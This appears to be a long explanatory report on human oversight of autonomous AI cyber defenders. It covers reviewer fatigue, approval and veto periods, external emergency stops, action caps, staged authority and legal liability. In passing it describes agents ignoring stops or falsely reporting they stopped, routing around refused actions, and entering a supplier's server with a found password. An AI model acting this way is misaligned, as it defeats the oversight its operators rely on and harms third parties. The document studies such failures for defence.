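In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on industrial plants to argue that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong, yet skills fade without use. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, and people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. An analyst who takes over from an AI defender at 02:25 does not have that time to prepare.

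Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

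She also noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and most SOCs have plenty of alarms. A defender that clears the routine alerts takes that practice away. It is unknown how much skill analysts lose as a result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in network operations, found no study devoted to how a working language-model agent affects the people around it over the long term.

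In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite mistakes. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an analyst approves every isolation. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when a SOC switches the defender off after a third false alarm about the payroll run. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the real event is. They also blamed managers who automate whatever they can and leave people the rest.

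People don't always stop using an automatic aid when it fails. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a sorting task to an automatic aid. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions and 50% under a heavy workload, and the share did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout the failure.

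### What experiments with reviewers found

Analysts can be selective about an AI's advice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied six experienced analysts at a university SOC who used an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not change anything. Over 108 tickets, the analysts reused its text in 91% and kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it proposed. They often knew something the assistant did not, for example that students on this network regularly set up a kind of connection that looks suspicious elsewhere.

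In these corrections to the recommended action, the analysts never added an action or chose a stronger one. On 26 tickets they also deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain, so a later reader would see a firmer conclusion than the assistant had reached. The analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and nobody independently checked the verdicts. The study therefore measures how far they relied on the assistant, but not how often they were right to do so.

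Smaller experiments are less encouraging. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), no unaided participant recognised a false positive from an intrusion detector. With one version of an AI aid, 53.8% did, and with another, nobody did. Only 13 people seem to have taken part, judging by the percentages. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants completed 16 of 30 security tasks by following a chatbot's incorrect advice, and some had said they distrusted it. Effort may partly explain these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work.

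Routine approval is also a weak barrier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people who approved or refused an AI agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). People who had first written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. But their rules had already decided some cases, so the comparison does not prove that writing rules made people careless.

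The effect of false alarms is easy to overstate. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups, totalling 51 people, mostly from a university, who each sorted 50 alarms. When 50% of the alarms were false, median precision (the share of escalated alarms that were real) was 80%. When 86% were false, it was 33%, and the work took about 40% longer. But both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. Someone who escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, so most of the drop comes from the higher share of false alarms. The extra time is better evidence of a burden. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show what happens late in a shift.

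### Seventy-two seconds per request

Suppose a defender sends one analyst 400 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. The analyst has 72 seconds for each request, with no breaks or other work. If a proper check takes five minutes, one analyst can do 96 in a shift, so the SOC needs five analysts on shift.

An attack that multiplies the requests tenfold leaves an analyst 7.2 seconds for each. The participants in the false-alarm experiment took 16 to 21 seconds on average to judge a simple alarm with six pieces of information. An analyst who still spends 72 seconds on each request will finish 50 of the 500 that arrive in the first hour, leaving 450, or nine hours' work. An attacker can cause this backlog on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down until they approve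 requests without looking.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and every request uses some of it, even a harmless one. Adding requests can therefore make oversight worse. This conclusion comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, but the arithmetic supports it.

If the defender handles alone the 90% of requests where a mistake would do little harm, the analyst has 12 minutes for each of the other 40. A tenfold surge cuts that back to 72 seconds. The SOC can also group requests by incident. If 4,000 requests belong to 40 incidents, the analyst again has 12 minutes for each incident, but one mistaken approval allows an average of 100 actions.

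### Approval and veto

Prior approval requires an available reviewer and a request that describes the action's consequences, which many requests don't do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weak review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effects.

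*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a reviewer may need information that the action on the screen doesn't show. Isolating one server may look harmless until the reviewer learns that the defender isolated its backup ten minutes earlier. Refusing a request may also fail to stop the agent. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. If a reviewer refuses to let the agent isolate a server, the tools should also reject a command that blocks the server's network port.

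Human approval slows the response but may catch more attacks. In a simulation based on 73 attack cases in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, human review of every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but contained only 17, partly because the model had classified some attacks as harmless, and 2 of its 16 actions a day were wrong. The simulation drew the reviewers' delays from an assumed distribution, so it doesn't show how well tired people decide.

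Under a veto period, the AI defender announces an action and carries it out after, say, 60 seconds unless somebody objects. If everyone is asleep, the action goes ahead even if it is a mistake, whereas a rule requiring approval would let a real attack continue. A veto needs a warning that reaches a phone outside the company's network, and it fails when a hundred warnings arrive in the same minute. A program that encrypts 50 files a second will encrypt 3,000 during the wait, so a veto period suits actions that can wait a minute.

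### An emergency stop outside the defender

Experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often, according to measurements by Anthropic that the Singapore Consensus cites. Interrupting an agent protects the network only if the agent actually stops.

Staff must be able to stop the AI defender without relying on the defender itself, because a faulty or compromised defender may ignore the command, or report that it has stopped and carry on. They must also be able to stop it without the company's network, since the defender may have isolated the security operations centre's computers or disabled the accounts of the staff who would stop it. Staff can keep a separate laptop with a mobile connection and an account that the defender cannot change, and use them to cancel the defender's credentials. The login service and the other tools then refuse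 its commands, including those already queued.

Shutting down the whole security product can make it impossible to release isolated computers remotely, because their connection to that product may be the only one they have left. A good emergency stop blocks new containments but leaves the release command and the logs working.

Stopping the defender during an attack is risky. Staff take over with little idea of what is happening, as the crew of Air France 447 did, and the intruder faces no automatic response. The intruder may even have provoked a few conspicuous mistakes so that annoyed staff would switch the defender off. Separate stops for each type of action reduce the danger. If the defender is wrongly isolating servers but correctly containing laptops, an analyst can stop only the server isolation.

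One person should be able to stop the system alone, because it can take dozens more wrong actions in the two minutes spent finding a colleague. Restarting it can require two people. Every stop should alert several others, in case an intruder is using a stolen account. The rules should also state in advance that a human stop takes priority, since the crews at Überlingen had no clear rule about which instruction to follow.

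### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The other forms of override are decisions that people make in advance, so they still work when the analyst is asleep.

Automatic expiry ends a containment after a set time, such as four hours, unless a person renews it. The timer must run outside the defender, for example in the login service. Expiry reverses mistaken containments that people have forgotten, but it is unsuitable for a server that still has ransomware on it. The defender may also repeat a containment as soon as it expires, so a second containment of the same target should need human approval.

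Rollback restores the settings from before an action. It needs a record of those settings that the defender cannot alter, and it fails if the situation has since changed. For example, if the organisation has dismissed an employee since yesterday, restoring yesterday's accounts gives that employee access again. Restoring many systems together can also overload the services they share, so staff need a tested order for restoring them, with the login service before the programs that rely on it.

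Separate code needs to enforce any hourly cap on the defender's actions and count the actions of all its copies together. The cap should count affected systems rather than commands, because one command can disconnect a network segment with 200 computers. It should also apply to any 60-minute period, because if the count resets on the hour, a defender with a cap of five can isolate five servers at 02:59 and five more at 03:00. An attacker can use up the cap with decoys before the real attack, so the defender should call a person well before it reaches the limit.

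The defender may never change anything on a list of untouchable systems, such as the emergency administrator account, the backups and a hospital's drug pumps. The list fails when it is out of date, or when the defender isolates something that a listed system depends on. For example, the list may include a pump's server but not the network switch that connects it. An intruder who learns the list also knows which systems the defender cannot change, so people have to watch those systems more closely.

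### A defender that isolates a server every two seconds

Suppose a larger company has 1,000 servers, and a faulty update makes its defender isolate a healthy one every two seconds. A person notices after ten minutes and stops it immediately, but by then it has isolated 300 servers. If a technician needs 15 minutes to check and reconnect each one, the repair takes 75 hours of work.

With a cap of five isolations an hour, the defender reaches its limit in ten seconds, and the repair takes an hour and a quarter. Without the cap, a person would have to notice the fault, understand it and stop the defender within those ten seconds to keep the damage that small. But if nobody notices for six hours, an hourly cap allows 30 isolations. Blocking the defender until a person has looked at the first five is safer.

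The cap allows more damage in a real attack. Suppose ransomware starts on 40 servers at once and encrypts 50 files a second on each. Without a cap, the defender would isolate all 40 in 80 seconds. With the cap, it isolates five, and the other 35 wait 20 minutes for an analyst, so the ransomware encrypts about 2 million more files.

If a wrong isolation costs $5,000, the cap saves 295 × $5,000, or about $1.5 million, in each runaway fault. If the 20-minute delay costs $20,000 per server, the cap adds 35 × $20,000, or $700,000, to the cost of each attack of this size. On these assumptions, the cap is worth having if runaway faults are at least about half as common as such attacks.

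A cap of five is probably too strict, though. Raising it to 20 would add $75,000 to the cost of each runaway fault but save $300,000 in each attack, so 20 is better unless faults are more than four times as common as attacks. The company could also let an analyst raise the cap from a phone during an attack. Or it could allow a milder action beyond the cap, such as blocking file sharing between servers, as long as that action has its own limit.

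### Keeping people able to intervene

An analyst who has never used the emergency stop may not find it in time. The SOC can run unannounced drills at night in which a copy of the defender isolates spare servers and the analysts lose their usual network connection. It should measure the time from the first wrong action to the stop, and from the stop to full recovery. Drills cannot cover every fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She argues that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

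Bainbridge also suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. In a SOC, analysts could investigate a sample of real alerts without seeing the defender's verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between assisted and unassisted tasks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that deciding before seeing the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, but doing this for all 400 requests would take too long. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

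The log that documents the defender's track record also helps a person who has to intervene. Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, recommends a recorder like an aircraft's black box, with a common clock so that investigators can tell what caused what. According to the review of AI in network operations, the person taking over must be able to recover the current theory of the incident, what remains uncertain, the actions already taken, who is responsible for what, and a safe next step.

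Explanations help most when people can check them quickly. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the original evidence, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about two months. But genuine evidence can support a wrong conclusion. In one case, the assistant looked up a real piece of malware and reported it as present on a computer, although nothing linked the two.

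The form of the explanation may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 students judge simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 82% when they could also open a short explanation. However, novices tended to trust fluent prose too much. Each person judged only four alerts per format, and Rajhans works for a security vendor, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

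Planting errors in the review queue helps the SOC correct the defender's track record and also shows whether reviewers are still checking. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) similarly injected artificial attacks into a SOC's data and compared the analysts' reports with the known truth. The SOC must make sure that its tools never carry out planted approval requests. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. Planted requests should therefore be rare, and the staff should know they exist.

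Suppose the SOC plants 20 errors among a month's 8,000 requests and the reviewers catch 14, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the SOC needs several months of results to detect a moderate decline. It should plant some errors at the end of shifts and some during a drill with ten times the usual number of requests. If reviewers catch most errors in the morning and few at night, the SOC should send them fewer requests or shorten their shifts before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

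## Granting authority in stages and taking it back

After a defender passes its tests, its owner should extend its authority over a given action in steps, rather than move it straight from shadow mode to acting unsupervised. The owner can reduce that authority again when something changes. Several governments recommended this approach in 2026, but they did not define the steps or say how much evidence each one needs.

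### What governments advised in 2026

In May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance for organisations on how to introduce AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers agents that are built on language models and used for any kind of work, including cyber defence.

The agencies recommend deploying an agent in phases, with the owner gradually giving it more access and independence. At first, the owner might confine the agent to an isolated test environment or a restricted set of commands. Under what the agencies call "graduated autonomy", the agent gains independence only while people still oversee it and understand what it does. The owner should keep evaluating the agent to decide when to widen its scope and when to reduce its autonomy and access after failures.

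The system's designers and operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies ask them to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior approval for high-impact actions. The agencies suggest human checkpoints for resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree, and for high stakes, requiring a person's approval as well. Agreement between agents gives only weak protection if they run on the same model.

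The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that its owner can go back to one that behaved well. They recommend automatic rules that cut an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. Until standards mature, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They give no error rates or trial lengths, so two organisations could claim to follow the advice with very different amounts of evidence.

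Australia's own advice deals more directly with automated defenders. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, first published on 27 May, limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop is a state-changing action, so the two rules are compatible only if "preapproved" means that a person has approved that type of action in advance, which the agency does not specify.

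On 6 July, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) repeated the three limits for automated responses on internet-facing services. It recommends patching those services automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or the patch is easy to roll back, and it advises boards to accept occasional brief outages. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face's systems, the Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature.

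Newer publications are no more permissive. On 12 August the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies joined Australia in publishing a shared edition of the May advice on cyber defence, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). On 20 August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents, pending formal guidance (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The centre tells organisations to maintain an emergency shutdown (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*) and warns them not to rely on prompts alone (quoted in DIGIT).

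### Whether the American strategy conflicts with this advice

The US government was more enthusiastic in March 2026. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promised to rapidly adopt and promote AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It also promised lighter regulation, so that cyber defence would not become a costly checklist.

The strategy and the joint guidance are mostly compatible. Two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, co-wrote the guidance and published it eight weeks after the strategy. The strategy does not specify which actions an agent may take without approval, so a government department could follow both by quickly deploying an agent that isolates office laptops within tight limits.

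The strategy and the six agencies' position are harder to reconcile for sensitive systems. The strategy calls for AI-powered tools to defend federal networks at scale, while the agencies would limit AI agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An AI tool that only advises analysts would satisfy both, but an agent that shuts down servers on a sensitive federal network would exceed the agencies' limit.

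The word "disruption" causes a larger problem. Just Security interprets it as covering offensive operations against adversaries, and operations inside someone else's network are rarely reversible. The gap between the two policies will depend on how the government carries out its strategy. The national cyber director had promised an action plan, but it did not appear with the strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026).

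No American agency co-wrote the August edition. That is weak evidence of a split, because Australia had published the original alone. The same agency can also be both enthusiastic and cautious. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre plans Cyber Shield, a system in which autonomous agents would defend government networks and critical infrastructure in real time.

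### Five steps for one action

The procedure in the table combines published guidance with judgement and is not an official standard. Published guidance supports increasing autonomy gradually, limiting it to narrow and reversible actions, making an executive accountable, and reducing autonomy after a failure. The division into five steps, the veto period, the signatories other than that executive, and the amounts of evidence are judgements that an organisation should adjust to its own risks.

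| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | Who signs | What sends the defender back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Passed tests in a cyber range, and a failure table for this action | Read-only account | Head of the SOC | Any attempt to change something |
| Action after approval | Precision above the threshold for this action, no mass error, and a measured miss rate on staged attacks | One target per request, and a list of excluded targets | Head of the SOC and the owner of the affected systems | A proposal to act on an excluded target, or a command that falsely reports success |
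| Action after a veto period | Commands and reversals work, and reviewers catch planted errors | An hourly cap, and someone on shift | The same two people | Warnings that reach nobody, or a burst of mistakes that reaches the cap |
| Action with immediate notice | Mistakes that nobody vetoed did little harm | The same cap, and someone on shift who can reverse the action | The accountable executive | Reversals slower than the agreed time, or an attacker who provokes actions |
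| Unsupervised action with later review | A record that includes nights and unusual days, a successful stop drill, and a check of the record by someone outside the SOC | The same cap, review by the next working day, and an expiry date | The accountable executive | A missed review, an unexplained error, or any of the problems above |

An action doesn't have to reach the last step. Wiping a machine, for example, should stay at approval permanently.

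At the veto step, the defender goes ahead if nobody responds. This is useful because the organisation learns how much harm comes from the mistakes nobody vetoes, while people can still stop most mistakes.

### Isolating laptops at an invented insurer

Suppose an insurance company has 20,000 staff laptops and wants its defender to isolate infected ones. It uses the earlier estimates of $200 for a needless isolation and $20,000 for a delayed response to a real attack, which give a threshold of about 1%. All the figures are invented.

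In four weeks of shadow mode, the defender proposes 240 isolations. Analysts find that 40 are right, a precision of 17%. Of the 200 mistakes, 120 occur on one night, when the IT department installs new accounting software. The insurer refuses to move to the next step. The vendor corrects the rule that caused those 120 mistakes, and the insurer runs the defender in shadow mode for two more weeks, including another night of software installation.

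| Step | Weeks | Proposed | Right | Needless | Needless and carried out | Median time to restore | Staged attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, old rule | 4 | 240 | 40 | 200 | 0 | None isolated | 6 of 60 |
| Shadow mode, corrected rule | 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 | None isolated | 3 of 30 |
| Approval | 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 70 minutes | 2 of 20 |
| Five-minute veto | 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 45 minutes | 2 of 20 |
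| Immediate notice | 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 30 minutes | 1 of 20 |

In the approval step, analysts refuse 60 of the 80 needless isolations, but also 2 of the 40 justified ones. Restoring a laptop takes 70 minutes because the help desk has to ask the SOC to release it. Once the insurer lets the help desk release laptops directly, restoring one takes less time. In the veto step, analysts stop 30 needless isolations, all during office hours, so the veto gives almost no protection at night.

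With immediate notice, all 80 needless isolations go ahead, 60 more in four weeks than with the approval step. Those 60 cost $12,000, or $300 for each of the 40 infected laptops, so acting immediately is worthwhile if a delayed response costs more than $300 per infected laptop on average. It would still be worthwhile if the $20,000 estimate of that cost were sixty times too high.

Since the correction, the defender has missed 8 of 90 staged attacks, so its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 4% and 17%. This is a reason to keep the analysts who look for intrusions that the defender did not report. It is not a reason to keep the approval requirement, because the defender would miss the same attacks even if it needed approval to act.

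The defender has also made 420 proposals since the correction without choosing a laptop on the excluded list. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of that error is about 0.7%, or higher if the cases resemble each other. The insurer therefore uses separate code to enforce the list instead of relying on the defender.

After eighteen weeks, the accountable executive signs a permission that lets this version of the defender isolate staff laptops without human approval, except those on the excluded list. It may isolate up to ten laptops in any 60 minutes and thirty a day. When it reaches either limit, it stops isolating laptops and calls a person.

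A needless isolation may cost more at night because nobody restores the laptop until morning. If a night worker loses a whole shift, at a cost of $700, the threshold rises to about 3.4%. The defender's precision of 33% is still far higher, but the insurer would benefit from having one person on call to release laptops.

### Why administrator accounts need their own record

Suppose the vendor now suggests letting the defender disable administrators' accounts too, since it has made 420 decisions without a serious error. None of those decisions involved an administrator's account. The defender identified infected laptops mainly by the programs running on them, but it would have to recognise a stolen administrator account by how it was being used. Administrators often work at night, connect to many machines in a row and use the same tools as intruders, so a model that is good at recognising infected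 laptops may be poor at recognising stolen administrator accounts.

The limits that reduced the harm from mistakes on laptops do not work for administrators either. If the insurer has 15 administrators, a cap of ten actions an hour would let the defender disable two-thirds of their accounts before anyone responded. Some administrator accounts belong to programs, such as the nightly backup, which would stop working without alerting anyone. An attacker might also provoke the defender into disabling the accounts of the people who could remove him.

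The insurer could not collect enough evidence from ordinary work. If the defender proposed disabling one administrator's account a month, it would take 25 years to reach the 300 error-free decisions needed to put an upper bound of 1% on its error rate. Testers could produce cases faster by staging attacks, but they would need to imitate many kinds of legitimate administration as well as many kinds of attack.

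Disabling administrator accounts also fails two of the three Australian limits. It is not narrow, because many systems depend on each administrator, and it is reversible only while another administrator can log in. The insurer should therefore keep requiring human approval for this action and send each request to two people's phones. Meanwhile, it could let the defender try a milder action, such as ending an administrator's session and requiring a new login with a physical security key. This would delay a genuine administrator by no more than a minute but block an intruder who had only a password. The milder action would need its own shadow-mode trial.

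### Updates, new tools and near misses

A change that restarts part of the track record also weakens the case for the permission based on it. When the vendor releases a new model, the insurer can run it in shadow mode while the old one keeps its authority. Suppose the old model proposes 120 isolations over four weeks and the new one proposes 130, with 110 in common. Analysts then need to study only the 30 isolations that just one model proposed, plus some staged attacks. If the vendor replaces the old model without giving the insurer a choice, the defender should need human approval again until the insurer has compared the two.

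The insurer also needs to be able to return to the old model if the new one performs badly. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that buyers ask whether they can roll back or isolate the AI components without disrupting core security functions. The insurer should settle this before signing the contract, since the vendor may have no plan to support two versions.

A new tool can change what existing permissions allow. If the insurer lets the defender edit firewall rules, which control traffic between parts of the network, the defender could cut off a whole office with one rule, even though it is allowed to isolate only ten laptops an hour. The six agencies warn that agents may chain tools in ways nobody expected. The new tool should therefore start in shadow mode, and any laptops it later cuts off should count toward the existing hourly cap.

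When the network changes, the defender needs to return to an earlier stage only on the affected part. If the insurer buys a competitor with 3,000 laptops, the defender can start in shadow mode on those laptops and keep its authority over the original 20,000.

A near miss is an error that luck or a limit stopped from doing serious harm. Suppose the claims department installs a new telephone program on 400 laptops, and the defender mistakes it for malware. It isolates ten laptops in six minutes before the cap stops it. The direct cost is only $2,000, but without the cap the defender could have isolated all 400, and the insurer should respond as if it had. The insurer should require human approval for laptop isolation again, find the cause and replay the event with the corrected rule. If the correction works and affects nothing else, it may be enough for the defender to spend two weeks isolating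 laptops with immediate notice to staff before it acts unsupervised again.

An attacker may have provoked the errors, so the insurer should check for this and call in extra analysts whenever it reduces the defender's authority. An attacker could also trigger automatic rules that restrict permissions. These rules should normally require human approval for the defender's actions again instead of switching it off, so that it can still propose actions.

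Authority may also need to shrink even when the software has not changed. If the only person who can release laptops at night leaves the company, or the SOC falls a week behind with its reviews, a mistake does more harm than it would have when the executive signed.

### When authority should lapse

An expiry date forces someone to review the evidence again. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) say that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months. The exact period is a judgement, but six months is reasonable for authority to isolate laptops, and three months for actions with a wider reach.

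The organisation can enforce the date by giving the defender a credential that expires. If nobody renews it, the defender can still propose isolations but can no longer carry them out. The credential should expire on a working morning, after several warnings, so that the organisation does not lose its automatic response at midnight on a public holiday.

Renewal does little if an executive signs the same form every six months without reading it, so the form should state how many isolations were needless, how long restoration took, how many staged attacks the defender missed and what has changed since the last signature. The insurer might also decide in advance that authority ends if median restoration time exceeds an hour or precision falls below 10%. Precision of 10% would still be well above the economic threshold, but such a large drop from 33% would mean something had changed.

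### Who answers for a wrong action

A program cannot be sued or dismissed, so people and companies must answer for what it does. In general, the organisation that runs the defender answers to its customers and staff, because it chose to let the software act. It may be able to recover some of its losses from the vendor. The details depend on the country, the contract and the type of harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations make one named executive accountable for the risks of using AI. It also says that accountability for outcomes should remain with the human cyber defender. If that means the analyst on shift, holding them accountable for unsupervised actions is unfair, because they were not supposed to be watching. The person who authorised the action should answer for whether the evidence and limits were adequate. Analysts should answer for the approvals and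 reviews their job included, provided they had time to do them properly.

If the insurer's defender needlessly isolates one laptop while acting within its limits, the insurer should bear the cost and blame nobody, because it expected such mistakes. If an executive extended the permission to servers without a trial, the executive should answer for the resulting outage. If the vendor changed the model without the notice the contract requires, the insurer may have a claim against the vendor.

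That claim may recover only a small part of the loss. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike has argued that their contract limits its liability to a few million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta alleges that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable, but the dispute shows why a customer should write down exactly which changes it permits.

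Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says strong contracts can help allocate the clearer risks of autonomous defence but cannot adequately cover regulatory penalties, customers' claims and damage to reputation. Financial companies that rely on an automated defender remain responsible for meeting their regulators' security standards. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires the management of many important organisations to approve and oversee cyber-security measures, and member states must be able to hold managers liable for breaches.

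The EU's revised product liability rules cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and some lost data without proving that the maker was negligent, although they must still show that the product was defective. A patient injured by a wrong shutdown might have a claim against the vendor, but the insurer could not claim for lost business under these rules.

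### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, but it is doubtful whether reviewing actions the next morning would count as oversight during use.

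Most automated defenders probably fall outside this duty. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cyber security should not qualify as safety components. So a defender that only isolates infected laptops at a water company would not be high-risk on that ground, even though a mistake could affect the company's work.

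The exclusion appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. It also covers only software used "solely" for cybersecurity, so software that detects intruders and also regulates pumps may count as a safety component. A product that watches for disloyal employees might be high-risk too, because the Act also covers some systems that monitor and evaluate people at work. Even where Article 14 does not apply, it is a useful checklist for the person who signs the permission.

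### The boundary of one's own network

An organisation can generally authorise its defender to isolate its own computers, block traffic at its own boundary and disable accounts it controls, subject to employment, privacy and safety law. Its authority is less clear over a contractor's laptop, an employee's personal phone or a server it rents from a cloud provider. The contract or the owner's written consent should state which actions the defender may take on those devices.

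Entering somebody else's computer without permission is usually a crime, even if that computer is attacking you. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits many kinds of intentional unauthorised access and has no exception for victims who strike back. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill became law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access and unauthorised acts that impair a computer.

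A 2015 American law, which Congress had extended only until September 2026, expressly allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent. It did not cover measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system. For example, the insurer could block an attacker's server at its own firewall, but could not send that server a command to delete stolen files. The server might also be an innocent company's computer that the attacker had taken over.

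The US strategy of March 2026 may eventually change this. The White House wants to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. The Congressional Research Service compares this to the long debate about "hacking back", and lists open questions, including who would approve the targets and whether companies would be protected from liability. The strategy does not amend any criminal law, so it gives an automated defender no new permission.

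An agent can also cross the boundary without anyone intending it. Suppose the insurer's defender traces an infection to a supplier's server, finds a working password in a file and logs in to remove the malware without the supplier's permission. Criminal liability often depends on intent, which would be hard to establish here, but the supplier could still sue the insurer for any damage. The insurer should therefore keep a list of the devices and accounts it is entitled to change, and its tools should reject any command aimed at anything else.
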